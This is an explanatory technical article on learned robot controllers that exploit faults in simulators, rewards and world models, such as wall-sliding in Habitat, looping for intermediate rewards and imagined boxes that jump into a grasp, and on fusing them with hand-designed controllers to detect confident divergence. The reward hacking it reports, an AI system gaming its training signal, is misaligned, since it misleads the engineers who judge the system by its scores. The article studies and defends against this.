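# Learned robot policies that exploit training faults and diverge from a prior controller, and how to detect it at deployment

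## The learned policy, the prior controller and why they disagree

A mobile robot needs a controller, a rule that turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers can write that rule by hand, using geometry and physics, or train a neural network to find it by trial and error. Training usually happens in a simulator because it is slow on real hardware and breaks things. Hand-written controllers for moving among obstacles tend to be dependable but inefficient. Learned controllers are often faster, but they can behave erratically in places unlike their training environments. Some researchers therefore run both on the same robot and combine the outputs. It is hard to decide what the robot should do when the two controllers issue opposite commands and both have low uncertainty estimates.

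### Learning in simulation

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with trial and error. The state, s, is a list of numbers describing the robot's situation at one moment, and the action, a, is the command it executes. A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action the environment returns a number, the reward r, and training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, which is the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

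R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so a policy gets a higher return by reaching the same reward sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 adds 0.37 to the return if it arrives after 100 steps and 0.13 if it arrives after 200.

Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Controller Fusion*, trained a policy of this kind for a wheeled robot with a laser scanner. The state had 19 numbers: the 180-degree scan reduced to 15 bins, the angle and distance to the goal, and the last speed and turn commands. The action had two numbers, speed and turn, each between −1 and 1. The robot started at one end of a simulated arena and had 500 steps to reach the goal at the other. The reward was 1 within a set distance of the goal and 0 everywhere else. It had no term for keeping clear of walls or driving smoothly, so the effect of a collision on the return depended entirely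 on what the simulator did to the robot afterwards.

No simulator is exact. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2025) distinguishes the reality gap, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the performance gap, the difference in expected return when the same policy runs in each. The causes of the reality gap are mostly ordinary simplifications. Simulators treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid, replace friction and contact with simple formulas, and rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and reduces motor torque. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) sorts the differences by whether they affect what the robot observes, what its action does, which state follows, or what reward it collects.

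A reality gap does not always produce a performance gap, because a policy that is robust to the differences between simulation and reality will still transfer. Performance drops when the policy's high score depends on those differences. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can do very well in simulation simply by abusing modelling inaccuracies and the simulator's corner cases. An exploit is behaviour that earns reward in training only because of a fault in the simulator, the reward or the training setup.

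### The artificial potential field

A prior controller is a hand-designed controller for the same task. "Prior" means that it existed before the learning began, and doesn't refer to prior distributions in statistics. Rana and colleagues used an artificial potential field for their navigation robot. This method is associated above all with Khatib's *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots* (1986), which describes the goal as an "attractive pole" and the obstacles as "repulsive surfaces". The robot moves roughly like a ball rolling across a landscape with a hill around every obstacle and the goal at the lowest point.

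A follow-up paper by much the same group, Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, gives the formulas. The landscape is the sum of two potentials,

P_goal = ½ζ₁d and P_obstacle = ½ζ₂(1/D)²,

where d is the distance to the goal, D depends on the distance to the obstacle, and ζ₁ and ζ₂ are positive constants that the engineer tunes. The robot heads down the steepest slope, F = −∇(P_goal + P_obstacle), and a simple feedback rule converts that direction into speed and turn commands. If D is just the distance, the pull of the goal has the same strength everywhere while the push from a wall grows as 1/D³. Halve the distance to the wall and it pushes eight times as hard.

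One of the method's two well-known weaknesses is that the pull toward the goal and the push away from obstacles can cancel at a point other than the goal, called a local minimum, where the robot stalls. Khatib acknowledged this problem for cluttered environments, and Pritamani (2026), in *Frontier Voltage Boost Laplacian Path Planning*, still describes potential fields as particularly prone to it in maps with narrow passages.

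The other weakness is oscillation. A robot drifts towards the left wall of a corridor, the wall pushes it right, the steering responds late, and by then the right wall is pushing it back. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, analysed the effect and reproduced it on CARMEL, a robot of about 125 kg. They switched off its ultrasonic sensors and typed the obstacles into its map, so sensor noise could not be to blame. In a wide corridor CARMEL adjusted smoothly to a bulge in the wall. In a narrow one the same bulge set off swings that ended in a collision. Their condition for stable motion, with repulsion falling as the square of distance, is

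L³ > 4W²V(T + τ)f,

where L describes the size of the passage, W is the robot's width, V its speed, T the time between sensor updates, τ the lag of the steering motor and f the ratio of repulsion to attraction. A faster robot or a slower steering loop needs a wider corridor.

Koren and Borenstein thought the corridor oscillation was inherent in the method, so they abandoned it. *Kinodynamic Motion Planning* (2016) disagrees, attributing the oscillation to a bad coupling between the field and the robot's motor control that a better design would remove. This disagreement matters little for the robot discussed here, because the variant that Rana and colleagues used did oscillate. It took 271 seconds on their first real-world route, while the combined system took 184.

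Rana and colleagues assume that the prior controller is risk-averse, meaning that it avoids endangering the robot or its surroundings. In 2021 they calibrated it and added scripted conditions to make it so. The assumption is reasonable but not guaranteed to hold. The prior controller completed every real route in the 2020 and 2021 tests, but the robot CARMEL, steered by a potential field, hit a wall in a narrow corridor at 0.8 metres per second. Rana and colleagues capped their robots at 0.25 metres per second.

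### Opposite commands in a corridor

Suppose a wheeled robot with a forward-facing 180-degree laser scanner is driving down a narrow corridor, close to the wall on its right. It accepts a speed command and a turn command, each between −1 and 1, and positive turn values steer it left, away from the wall. The prior controller outputs a turn of +0.6, but the learned policy outputs −0.6, towards the wall.

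A divergence is a large difference between the two controllers' actions in the same state. In this example it is 1.2, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 2. The numbers are illustrative, but the setting is close to a real one. In 2020, Rana and colleagues tested their robot on two routes, one of which ran through narrow corridors it had not encountered in training. When the policy ran alone, the robot collided on both routes and showed what they called random reversing. The two controllers also use different inputs. The prior controller reads the full scan, while the policy gets 15 bins, each covering 12 degrees.

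Why might the policy turn towards the wall?

The policy may disagree with the prior controller because its own action is better. If the prior controller is in the middle of an oscillation, +0.6 may be the start of the next swing, and a turn the other way steadies the robot. Rana, Talbot and colleagues saw something similar in an earlier system, described in *Residual Reactive Navigation* (2019). They trained a network to add a correction to a potential-field controller and plotted the two contributions. In some stretches the network's contribution opposed the prior controller's turn and so slowed its swing from left to right. The 2020 policy also outperformed its prior controller in the arenas where it had trained. It needed 126 steps on average, compared with 207 for the prior controller, and scored 0.946 against 0.793 on a measure that combines reaching the goal with taking a short path.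 It could not have done this without diverging from the prior controller, so training is meant to produce some divergence.

The corridor may instead be an out-of-distribution state, one unlike those in training. A neural network returns an output for any input, even one its training gave it no information about. When Rana and colleagues tested the 2020 policy in a simulated environment it had not been trained in, its score fell from 0.946 to 0.608, below the prior controller's 0.666 there. They also attributed the real-world collisions to poor generalisation. The laser readings carried over from simulation well enough for the group to transfer its policies without further training. In 2021 they pointed instead to the obstacles, whose shapes and layout in a real office differed from those in the arenas.

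Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training experience. It differs from randomness in the policy's output. The 2020 policy's training algorithm rewards varied actions, so a wide spread of actions is a poor indicator of whether the state is familiar. The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of networks on the same task from different random starts and compare their outputs. The networks should propose similar actions where training supplied plenty of evidence, but nothing forced them to agree elsewhere. Rana and colleagues trained five networks and used the variance of their proposed actions as the estimate. On the real robot, the variance rose where the policy had crashed when running alone, which is encouraging but covers only one spot on one route.

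The prior controller is not trained, so its uncertainty reflects sensor noise rather than missing training experience. Rana and colleagues estimated it by adding simulated noise to the laser scan, running the controller many times, and measuring how much its commands varied. A low value means that the command is stable under noise, but the command may still be wrong.

The remaining possibility is that the policy is exploiting a fault in the simulator. Suppose the simulator let the robot slide along walls without penalty, so that steering into them was the quickest way down a corridor. The policy would have done this thousands of times in training, so the state would be familiar. Every network in the ensemble may well have learned the same behaviour, since they all trained in the same simulator. Their outputs would then agree, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty would be low even though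 the action is bad.

The robot computes the same gap of 1.2 in all three cases. The policy should keep control if its action is better, but the prior controller should take over if the state is unfamiliar or the policy is exploiting a training fault. An uncertainty estimate can in principle identify the unfamiliar state. It is much less useful for separating a better action from an exploit, because in both cases the two controllers can diverge widely while each has low uncertainty. The detection problem is to determine whether such a confident disagreement reflects a better action or an exploit.

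The 2019 robot shows how similar useful and harmful disagreement can be. Its prior controller could only drive forwards, with speed commands from 0 to 1, while the learned correction could make the robot reverse. Reversing got it out of corners and away from obstacles that were too close, but also sent it into a wall that its forward-facing scanner could not see. Rana and colleagues attributed this to the missing rear sensors, so it is not a clear case of an exploit. But a detector that measured only the distance from the prior controller's command could have given both kinds of reversing the same score.

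### The problem as stated in 2020

The 2020 system drew a single fused action from the combined action distributions of both controllers, giving more weight to the controller with the lower uncertainty. In the paper's conclusion, Rana and colleagues wrote that the system could not handle cases where "both the prior and policy are confident on totally different actions", because the combined distribution then stagnates. They added that this may happen if the policy exploits an unwanted behaviour during training and so acts very differently from the prior controller.

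Rana and colleagues suggested always falling back to the prior controller in cases of total disagreement. In the corridor, the robot would execute +0.6 and ignore the policy. This is simple and, if the prior controller is cautious, safe. But the robot would lose the benefit of the policy wherever it confidently and correctly departs from the prior controller, and much of the gain from learning may lie in those states. The size of this loss depends on how often the policy is right when the two confidently disagree, which the paper does not report. The paper also does not define total disagreement, so a gap of 1.2 may or may not qualify. Rana and colleagues described the case as something that may occur, reported no experiment that produced it, and left the remedy to future work.

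Rana and colleagues returned to this difficulty in the limitations section of the 2021 paper, but did not mention exploits. They described situations with several distinct good actions, where the two controllers are highly confident in opposing actions and averaging them could be unsafe. They called for a more expressive combined distribution, such as a mixture of Gaussians, which can have more than one peak. A mixture would keep +0.6 and −0.6 as separate candidates but would not indicate which one the robot should execute.

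## How faults in a simulator or reward become learned behaviour

In the corridor example, the simulator let the robot slide along walls without penalty. A policy can learn to steer into walls in such a simulator without anyone programming it to. Early in training, the policy explores by acting almost at random, so the robot bumps into a wall in some episodes. If it slides forward instead of stopping, it reaches the goal sooner and the episode ends with a higher return. The training algorithm then changes the network to make the actions in high-return episodes more probable. Because the algorithm uses only the return to evaluate behaviour, it reinforces a shortcut that depends on a software fault as much as good driving that earns the same return.

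Even a small advantage can be enough for a policy to learn the sliding route. Suppose the ordinary route takes 120 steps and the sliding route takes 100. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the returns are about 0.30 and 0.37, a ratio of 1.22. A simple learning rule reweights each behaviour in proportion to its return, so every round of training multiplies the odds of sliding by 1.22. A policy that slides in 1% of episodes at first will slide in about half of them after 23 rounds and in 99% after 46. Practical algorithms use more complicated updates but also favour the behaviour with the higher return. After training, the policy gives the sliding action a high probability, and its weights contain no record that the reward was undeserved.

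Simulators also contain faults that worsen a policy's results. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) describes a can that a robot had put down correctly. Within one physics step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 metres per second with no part of the robot touching it. Such ejections were frequent across the ten robot models in that audit. Training steers a policy away from situations where faults lower its reward and towards those where faults raise it, so the faults that shape the finished behaviour tend to be the ones that raise reward.

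### Sliding along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, found the wall-sliding exploit in Habitat, an indoor-scene simulator that had hosted a navigation challenge that year. They were testing whether policies that do better than others in simulation also do better on a robot. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a 6.5 by 10 metre room, in three layouts of increasing difficulty, then scanned each layout with a 3D camera and loaded the scans into Habitat so that the same episodes could run in simulation and on the robot. The robot, a small wheeled LoCoBot with a camera, could drive forward 0.25 metres, turn 30 degrees either way, or stop. It succeeded if it stopped within 0.2 metres of the goal in at most 200 steps.

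Nine policies were tested, each trained for 500 million steps in scans of 72 other buildings. They differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used for training. Each policy drove five routes per layout, three times each, for a total of 405 runs on the robot, or about 40 hours of driving, and another 405 in simulation. The measure was the correlation between simulated and real scores across the nine policies. The closer it is to 1, the better comparisons in simulation carry over to the robot.

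Under the challenge's settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. Nearly every policy reached the goal almost every time in simulation, while the real success rates varied widely. Kadian and colleagues also measured success weighted by path length (SPL), which gives full marks only for reaching the goal by the shortest path. The correlation for SPL was 0.603, and nine of the 36 pairs of policies ranked in a different order in simulation than in reality.

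One cause was Habitat's collision rule, which slid the simulated robot along the surface of any obstacle it drove into. Many game engines do this because it makes control smoother for human players. The real robot has bump sensors that stop it on contact. Habitat also measured each sliding step as a straight line between its start and end positions, even where that line passed through a wall, so some measured paths were shorter than the shortest possible path.

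Kadian and colleagues then tried sliding on and off, each with eleven levels of simulated motor noise, to find the setting with the highest correlation. The best setting had no sliding and no noise. It raised the correlation to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and reduced the number of reversed pairs to five. They changed only the simulator used for testing, so the simulated scores tracked real performance more closely, but none of the nine policies improved. They also chose the best of 22 settings using the same policies and the same room on which they report the gain, so 0.844 is probably a little too high.

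The paper's text claims that sliding policies "fail disastrously" in the real world, but its per-policy results are milder. Averaging them by training setting gives these SPL scores:

| Training setting | Scanned buildings, sliding on | Scanned buildings, sliding off | Real robot in the test room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding on (3 policies) | 0.61 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Sliding off (6 policies) | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.55 |

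In the scanned buildings, the three sliding-trained policies lost nearly half their score when sliding was turned off. The other six also lost some, though less, because sliding helps any policy that bumps into things, even one that hasn't learned to seek the walls. On the real robot, the sliding-trained policies did slightly better on average than the other six. This comparison is confounded because those three trained without motor noise and the other six trained with it. Still, it suggests that a policy that has learned an exploit can do reasonably well on real routes that offer few chances to use it, so an average score from a short real-world trial could easily miss the problem.

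*Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) later turned sliding off so that the agent could not exploit it.

Other physics faults have produced odder behaviour. Kadian and colleagues mention OpenAI's simulated hide-and-seek players, which used a flaw in the physics engine to "surf" on top of obstacles. More recently, in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a swimming policy with direct control of a robotic fish's motor in simulation commanded a rapid oscillation that the real motor does not reproduce. The simplified fluid model was reliable for moderate strokes but left out forces that matter in violent ones, and the paper calls anything the model cannot penalise "free reward". This explanation fits the behaviour, but the team never ran this policy on the real fish and concedes that its experiments do not prove the explanation.

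### Rewards that leave something out

Perfect physics does not help if the reward favours the wrong behaviour. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* describes a boat-racing game, Coast Runners, that also gave points for tricks. The learning agent maximised its score without taking part in the race. A collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, cited by Kadian and colleagues, includes simulated creatures meant to evolve ways of moving. Some grew tall, then fell and somersaulted instead of learning to walk. Falling is physically realistic, so the fault was probably that the score counted any kind of movement.

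Rana and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their 2019 navigation work. Earlier papers on laser-based navigation had used a dense reward, which gives rewards along the way to speed up learning. This biased the policy towards long, suboptimal paths to the goal.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Take an illustrative reward that pays c at every step and 1 on arrival. A route of N steps then has the return

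R = c(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) + γᴺ.

With γ = 0.99 and c = 0.02, a route of 100 steps earns 1.63 and a route of 200 steps earns 1.87. Longer routes earn more whenever c is above 1 − γ, which is 0.01 here, and shorter routes earn more when c is below it. A designer who chooses c by intuition could set it on either side of this threshold.

Rana and colleagues switched to a sparse reward given only at the goal, as in their 2020 system. This removes the incentive to take a detour but makes learning much harder, which is one reason to let a prior controller guide early exploration.

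An intermediate reward caused a similar problem in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues, 2026), which trained a four-legged robot to push a cube into a small football goal. A network scored each camera image, giving about 1 if it looked like part of a demonstration and 10 if the cube was in the goal. In training episodes of 64 steps, PPO, a standard algorithm, settled on repeatedly walking up to the cube and backing away, which kept earning the smaller reward. The researchers had to double the episode length to get a PPO policy worth deploying. Their own algorithm learned to push the cube at either length with the same reward, so a faulty reward does not guarantee an exploit. The outcome also depends on which behaviour the search finds first and whether it can escape that behaviour.

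A rising success rate can hide faults of this kind. *CriticHack* (2026) fine-tunes robot policies using a reward that a network computes from images, and checks the results against the simulator's internal state. As training goes on, task success rises while a specific unwanted behaviour becomes more common.

### Cues that hold only in the training scenes

A policy can also learn the wrong thing when both the physics and the reward are correct, because the training scenes are too alike. In the arena that Rana and colleagues used in 2020, the robot always started at one end and the goal always lay at the other, so the reward does not favour "drive towards the goal" over "drive to the far end". If the far wall in the laser scan is easier to learn from than the goal direction, the policy may come to depend on the wall. This example is hypothetical, but in an office with the goal round a corner,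 such a policy would drive past the turning while the prior controller steered into it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) links this to work by Langosco and colleagues on agents that earn high reward in training but pursue an unintended objective in deployment. It suggests treating the training scenes as an implicit model of the deployment scenes, and the behaviour as exploitation of that model's errors. On this view, the fault is the lack of variety in the training scenes. This is harder to spot than a bad collision rule because no line of the simulator's code is wrong and the two possible policies score the same in training.

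### Why the best simulated score is too high

Even a simulator that is right on average overstates how well its best policy will do. Let θ stand for the weights of the policy network and ξ for the physical parameters of one simulator, such as masses, friction and delays. J(θ, ξ) is the expected return of that policy in that simulator. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, treat ξ as uncertain and define the true quality of a policy as its average over all plausible values, J(θ) = E[J(θ, ξ)]. Training can only use a sample of n simulators, so it maximises an estimate:

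Ĵₙ(θ) = (1/n) Σ J(θ, ξᵢ).

For a policy chosen in advance, the estimate is correct on average, so E[Ĵₙ(θ)] = J(θ). But training chooses the policy after seeing the estimates. Call the truly best policy θ*. Whatever simulators the sample contains, the highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for θ*:

max Ĵₙ(θ) ≥ Ĵₙ(θ*).

Averaging both sides over all possible samples gives

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] ≥ E[Ĵₙ(θ*)] = J(θ*) = max J(θ).

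Muratore and colleagues call the difference between the two ends the simulation optimisation bias, and reach the same result through Jensen's inequality. The bias is never negative, and it is zero only if θ* has the highest return, or ties for it, in every sample. The real disappointment is usually larger, because training may pick a policy other than θ*, with a lower true return.

Two policies are enough to see it. Policy A has a true return of 0.6 and policy B of 0.5. The simulator misjudges each of them by 0.2, up or down with equal chance and independently. That gives four equally likely cases:

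| Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Policy chosen | Its estimated return | Its true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | A | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | B | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | A | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Average | | | 0.675 | 0.575 |

The engineer expects 0.675 on average and gets 0.575. The best policy is worth 0.6, so the optimisation bias, the average winning estimate minus the best policy's true value, is 0.075. Comparing more policies increases this bias. With ten policies all worth 0.6, at least one is overestimated in 1,023 samples out of 1,024, and the average winning estimate is almost 0.8. Reinforcement learning compares far more than ten policies, although similar policies share much of their error.

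Muratore and colleagues illustrate the bias with a person who lands at random on Mars or Venus and has to set the spring of a catapult so that their own expected flight is as low as possible. The bias shrinks as more planets are sampled, but with 30 it is still about 0.9 metres of height.

They turn the idea into a rule for when to stop training. The algorithm trains a candidate policy on one sample of simulators and several reference policies on fresh samples, then measures how much better each reference does than the candidate on the reference's own simulators. A large gap means that the candidate has fitted the peculiarities of its sample. Training starts again with more simulators until an upper confidence limit on the gap falls below a threshold that the engineer sets. The procedure runs without a robot, so its guarantee covers only new simulators drawn from the same distribution, and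 it extends to the real world only if that distribution could have produced it. The sim-to-real correlation of Kadian and colleagues has no such restriction, but it takes days of driving to measure.

An older line of work includes some real-world trials in the search for a controller. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, traces it to a 2010 hypothesis by Koos and colleagues that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena. If so, the controllers that rank highest in simulation are poor candidates for the real robot. The transferability approach of Koos, Mouret and Doncieux therefore searches for controllers that both perform well in simulation and are likely to transfer. It estimates transfer with a learned function that predicts a controller's real performance from its parameters. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013), a short introduction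 to the approach, describes it as a way to learn the simulation's limits automatically, but leaves open which prediction model to use and how to update it.

### What randomising the simulator corrects

Domain randomisation trains one policy across many simulators whose parameters vary at random. A policy that works only with one exact friction value will do badly in most of them, so training has to find one that depends less on exact values. Muratore and colleagues tested this in simulation by varying one parameter at a time, including ball mass, friction and action delay. The randomised policies kept their performance over a wider range of values than policies trained in a single simulator. On two real balancing machines, a tilting plate with a ball and a cart with a pole, most of the randomised policies worked without further training, unlike those from a single simulator.

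The method is still in use. *ReDex* (2026) trains policies for a robot hand while randomising object dynamics, controller gains, and observation and action noise. A person then physically corrects the fingers on the real hand, because surfaces, weights and worn hardware still differ from the simulation.

Randomisation cannot remove a fault that every variant shares. The simulated return splits into three parts:

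J(θ, ξᵢ) = J_real(θ) + e(θ) + d(θ, ξᵢ),

where J_real is the return in the real world, e is the error common to all variants and d is the error that changes from one variant to the next and averages out to zero. The mean over n variants is

Ĵₙ(θ) = J_real(θ) + e(θ) + (1/n) Σ d(θ, ξᵢ).

As n grows, the last term vanishes but e(θ) does not change, so more randomisation can make the wrong choice more certain. If policy B in the earlier example gains an extra 0.2 in every variant because it slides along walls, policy A still wins in one case out of four with one simulator. With many simulators, the estimates settle at 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, and B wins every time.

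In Habitat, the robot could still have slid in every episode even if an engineer had varied the lighting, floor friction and motor noise. Randomising the collision rule would have prevented this, but only someone who already suspected the rule would think to do it. Randomising the simulator doesn't remove reward faults either, because every variant normally uses the same reward.

Some simulator errors are structural, and changing parameters cannot correct them. In *PGDG* (2026), a two-armed robot handled a cardboard box that the simulator treated as rigid. The real box dented at the edges, which lowered the effective friction and changed the direction of the contact forces, and unexpected slipping became the main cause of failure in all the real tasks. Nothing suggests that the policy was exploiting the box's simulated rigidity. But no choice of mass or friction makes a rigid box dent, so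 a policy that did exploit it would have passed every simulated test with randomised parameters.

Another option is to restrict the policy to behaviour that the simulator models reliably. *ConCent* (2026) extracts the sequence of contacts from one real demonstration and ties training to it, so that the policy cannot exploit contacts that never occur in reality. The fish controller acts through a handful of gait parameters, so the simulated physics has to be accurate only for the motions those parameters can produce. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) clips a robot's planned actions to within a set distance of the demonstrated ones. All three restrictions also exclude good behaviour outside the permitted range, which removes some of the benefit of learning a policy.

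### Errors in learned world models

In much recent work, the simulator is a neural network called a world model. It learns from recordings to predict what a robot's sensors will register after an action, and the policy trains on those predictions. This avoids hand-written physics, which is attractive for tasks such as folding cloth. However, the model's faults are learned, so an engineer cannot find them by reading the code. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* treats a policy's exploitation of these faults as the same failure that roboticists call the sim-to-real gap.

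*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) shows how a gap in the recordings becomes an exploit. The team rebuilt world models for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from 10,000 rows of walking data that contained no falls. The models predicted held-out recordings accurately. Policies trained inside them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes, but in all 80 test episodes outside the model. Given the true history up to a fall, the models predicted it 0.2 seconds ahead in at most 12% of cases. So training did not penalize the policies for losing their balance.

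The audit also found that the failed policies' imagined states and commands lay 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of a working policy. This case differs from wall-sliding in a hand-written simulator because the recordings show which states the simulator has data for. Nothing in the policy itself signals this distance, because it trained in those imagined states throughout.

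Accuracy on held-out recordings is a poor test of a world model, because the recordings show what some earlier policy did and training pushes a new policy towards whatever scores well. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, recommends testing a world model by optimising a policy against it, which can expose errors that passive validation misses.

World models also tend to predict success when the robot would fail. *MiraBench* (2026) reports a case in which a humanoid robot failed to lift a milk carton, but the world model produced a clean video of the carton going up. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured the tendency on 240 action sequences from four robot policies, using a conventional simulator as the reference. For the baseline world models, the line relating predicted success y to actual success x was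 y = 0.919x + 0.087. A policy that never succeeds would therefore appear to succeed 9% of the time, while one that always succeeds would get about the right score. The error is largest for the worst policies, such as those at the start of training.

Small errors grow over a long imagined episode. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to the video model predicting each stretch of frames from frames it has already generated, so early mistakes feed into later ones. The policy's actions also drift away from those in the model's training recordings as the policy changes. Jiang and colleagues therefore start some imagined episodes midway through the task, close to the decisive moment, and update the world model with fresh data from the improved policy. On the longest tasks of LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, their method raised the success rate from 13.8% before reinforcement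 learning to 35.8%, while an earlier method without these measures left it unchanged.

Amigo and colleagues recorded exploits of this kind with a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, which had to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. They trained the policy inside a video world model built from 16.5 hours of recordings. In one imagined episode, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed well away and the box slid towards it, drawn by what they call an "invisible force". The group then ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, recorded the results, and retrained the world model on them. They did this seven times and collected 4.4 hours of recordings. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. This method is effective at finding faults that nobody would have thought to look for, but it requires a robot that can safely act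 out each exploit.

A smaller world model in the same study did much worse, and policies trained entirely inside it failed every real attempt on all three of the group's tasks. Its predictions were also overconfident on the humanoid task, where the spread among its sampled predictions was about a quarter of its actual error, compared with two thirds for the large model.

*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the reward a policy gets from exploiting faults, but leaves the faults in place. A second network scores each imagined clip for unreliability, H, between 0 and 1, and the policy receives (1 − αH) times the original reward. With α = 0.3 and H = 0.5, the reward for a success falls by 15%. On a real G1 robot, successes over two tasks rose from 27 of 40 attempts to 32 of 40, a result that Chen and colleagues rightly call preliminary. The best α differed between groups of tasks.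 The scoring network also learned from measures of image and motion quality, so a plausible-looking video of a lift that never happened may keep most of its reward.

A policy trained in an imperfect model does not always learn to exploit the model's errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each, and found only small differences. The method plans a short way ahead and replans at every step, which probably gives errors too little time to build up.

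## What training alongside the prior controller prevents, and what it does not

Engineers do not design a prior controller by maximising simulated return, so it is unlikely to rely on a fault in the simulator. A policy that stays near it during training should therefore encounter fewer exploits. How much this helps depends on how far the training method lets the policy diverge, and on whether that limit still applies when training ends.

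### Adding a learned correction

Residual learning adds the output of a network to the action of the prior controller:

a = ψ(s) + π_θ(s),

where ψ(s) is the prior controller's action and π_θ(s) is the learned correction. *Res-HIL* (2026) traces the method to Johannink and colleagues, who corrected a conventional feedback controller on a real assembly task, and to Silver and colleagues, who corrected hand-designed controllers for longer manipulation tasks. The range of the correction limits the divergence, and the limit never ends, because the robot executes the same sum after training.

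In the 2019 navigation system of Rana and colleagues, that range was very wide. The prior controller's turn command and the correction each lay between −1 and 1, and the software clipped their sum to the same interval. If the prior controller proposes +0.6 in the corridor, the corrected turn can be anything from −0.4 to +1, so the robot can still steer into the wall. The group chose this range so that the network could cancel the prior controller's action. The same range applied to speed, which allowed the reversing described earlier.

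Adding the learned correction to the prior controller's output did not preserve that controller's caution. On one real route, the corrected robot drove 45.7 metres in 274 seconds, while the prior controller alone needed 34.6 metres and 256 seconds. On the other route, the corrected robot collided, while the prior controller finished. Rana and colleagues attributed this to unfamiliar corridors, not an exploit, but either could produce a correction of this size.

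### Penalising divergence

KL-regularised training lets the policy choose any action but subtracts a penalty for differing from the prior controller. The objective is

J(θ) = E[Σ (γᵗrₜ − βD_KL(π_θ, ψ))],

where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the price. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means Δ apart, D_KL = Δ²/2σ². The gap of 1.2 in the corridor gives a divergence of 8 if σ is 0.3, but only 0.72 if σ is 1.

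A large enough gain in reward can outweigh this penalty. In the earlier example, sliding along the wall raised the return by about 0.067. Suppose the policy has to diverge by 1.2 for 20 steps to do this and otherwise copies the prior controller. With σ = 0.3, the total penalty is 160β, so the gain from sliding exceeds the penalty whenever β is below about 0.0004. With σ = 1, this threshold rises to about 0.005. A legitimate shortcut with the same gain and divergence incurs the same penalty, so no value of β deters the exploit while permitting the shortcut.

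The limit lasts as long as β stays above zero. Some versions loosen it gradually during training so that the policy can improve on a poor prior controller, though Rana and colleagues note that the right rate is hard to choose. The penalty changes only the network's updates, not the action the robot is about to try, so it offers limited protection during exploration.

### Mixing the two controllers while the policy learns

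Other methods let the prior controller influence the actions that the robot tries. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced CORE-RL, which mixes the two controllers' actions using a weight that is either fixed or adaptive. The adaptive weight depends on the temporal-difference error δ, the mismatch between a predicted return and the estimate one step later. In the form given by *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning* (2024), the learned policy's weight is

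w = 1/(1 + A(1 − e^(−C|δ|))),

where A and C are tuning constants. With A = 9, the weight is 1 when the prediction is perfect and approaches 0.1 when it is badly wrong. But training on a frequently repeated exploit should make its reward easy to predict. The error then shrinks and the prior controller loses its influence in the states where the policy is exploiting the fault.

Multiplicative Controller Fusion (MCF), the 2020 system, follows a timetable instead. Rana and colleagues multiplied the two action distributions and used a gate α to shift the result from one to the other:

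π′(a|s) = (1/Z) π_θ(a|s)^(1−α) ψ(a|s)^α,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If both distributions are Gaussians with the same spread, the mean of the result is (1 − α)μ_π + αμ_ψ, where μ_π and μ_ψ are the means of the policy and the prior controller. In the corridor, the average turn is +0.48 at α = 0.9, zero at α = 0.5 and −0.48 at α = 0.1.

The gate falls from 1 to 0 along an S-shaped curve that depends only on the number of training steps. By the end of training, the robot's actions come entirely from the policy, and nothing keeps them close to the prior controller's. Even before then, the gate affects only which experience the robot collects, because the learning objective has no term for staying close to the prior controller. In 2021 the group criticised its own gate because the policy keeps exploring new regions after the prior controller has stopped having any effect.

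Bayesian Controller Fusion (BCF), the 2021 system, replaces the timetable with uncertainty. The product of the two Gaussians has the mean

μ_φ = (μ_πσ_ψ² + μ_ψσ_π²)/(σ_ψ² + σ_π²),

where σ_π is the policy's uncertainty, estimated from an ensemble of ten networks, and σ_ψ is the prior controller's. The prior controller's share of the mean is therefore σ_π²/(σ_ψ² + σ_π²). With σ_ψ = 0.5, it is 80% when σ_π is 1 and about 4% when σ_π has fallen to 0.1.

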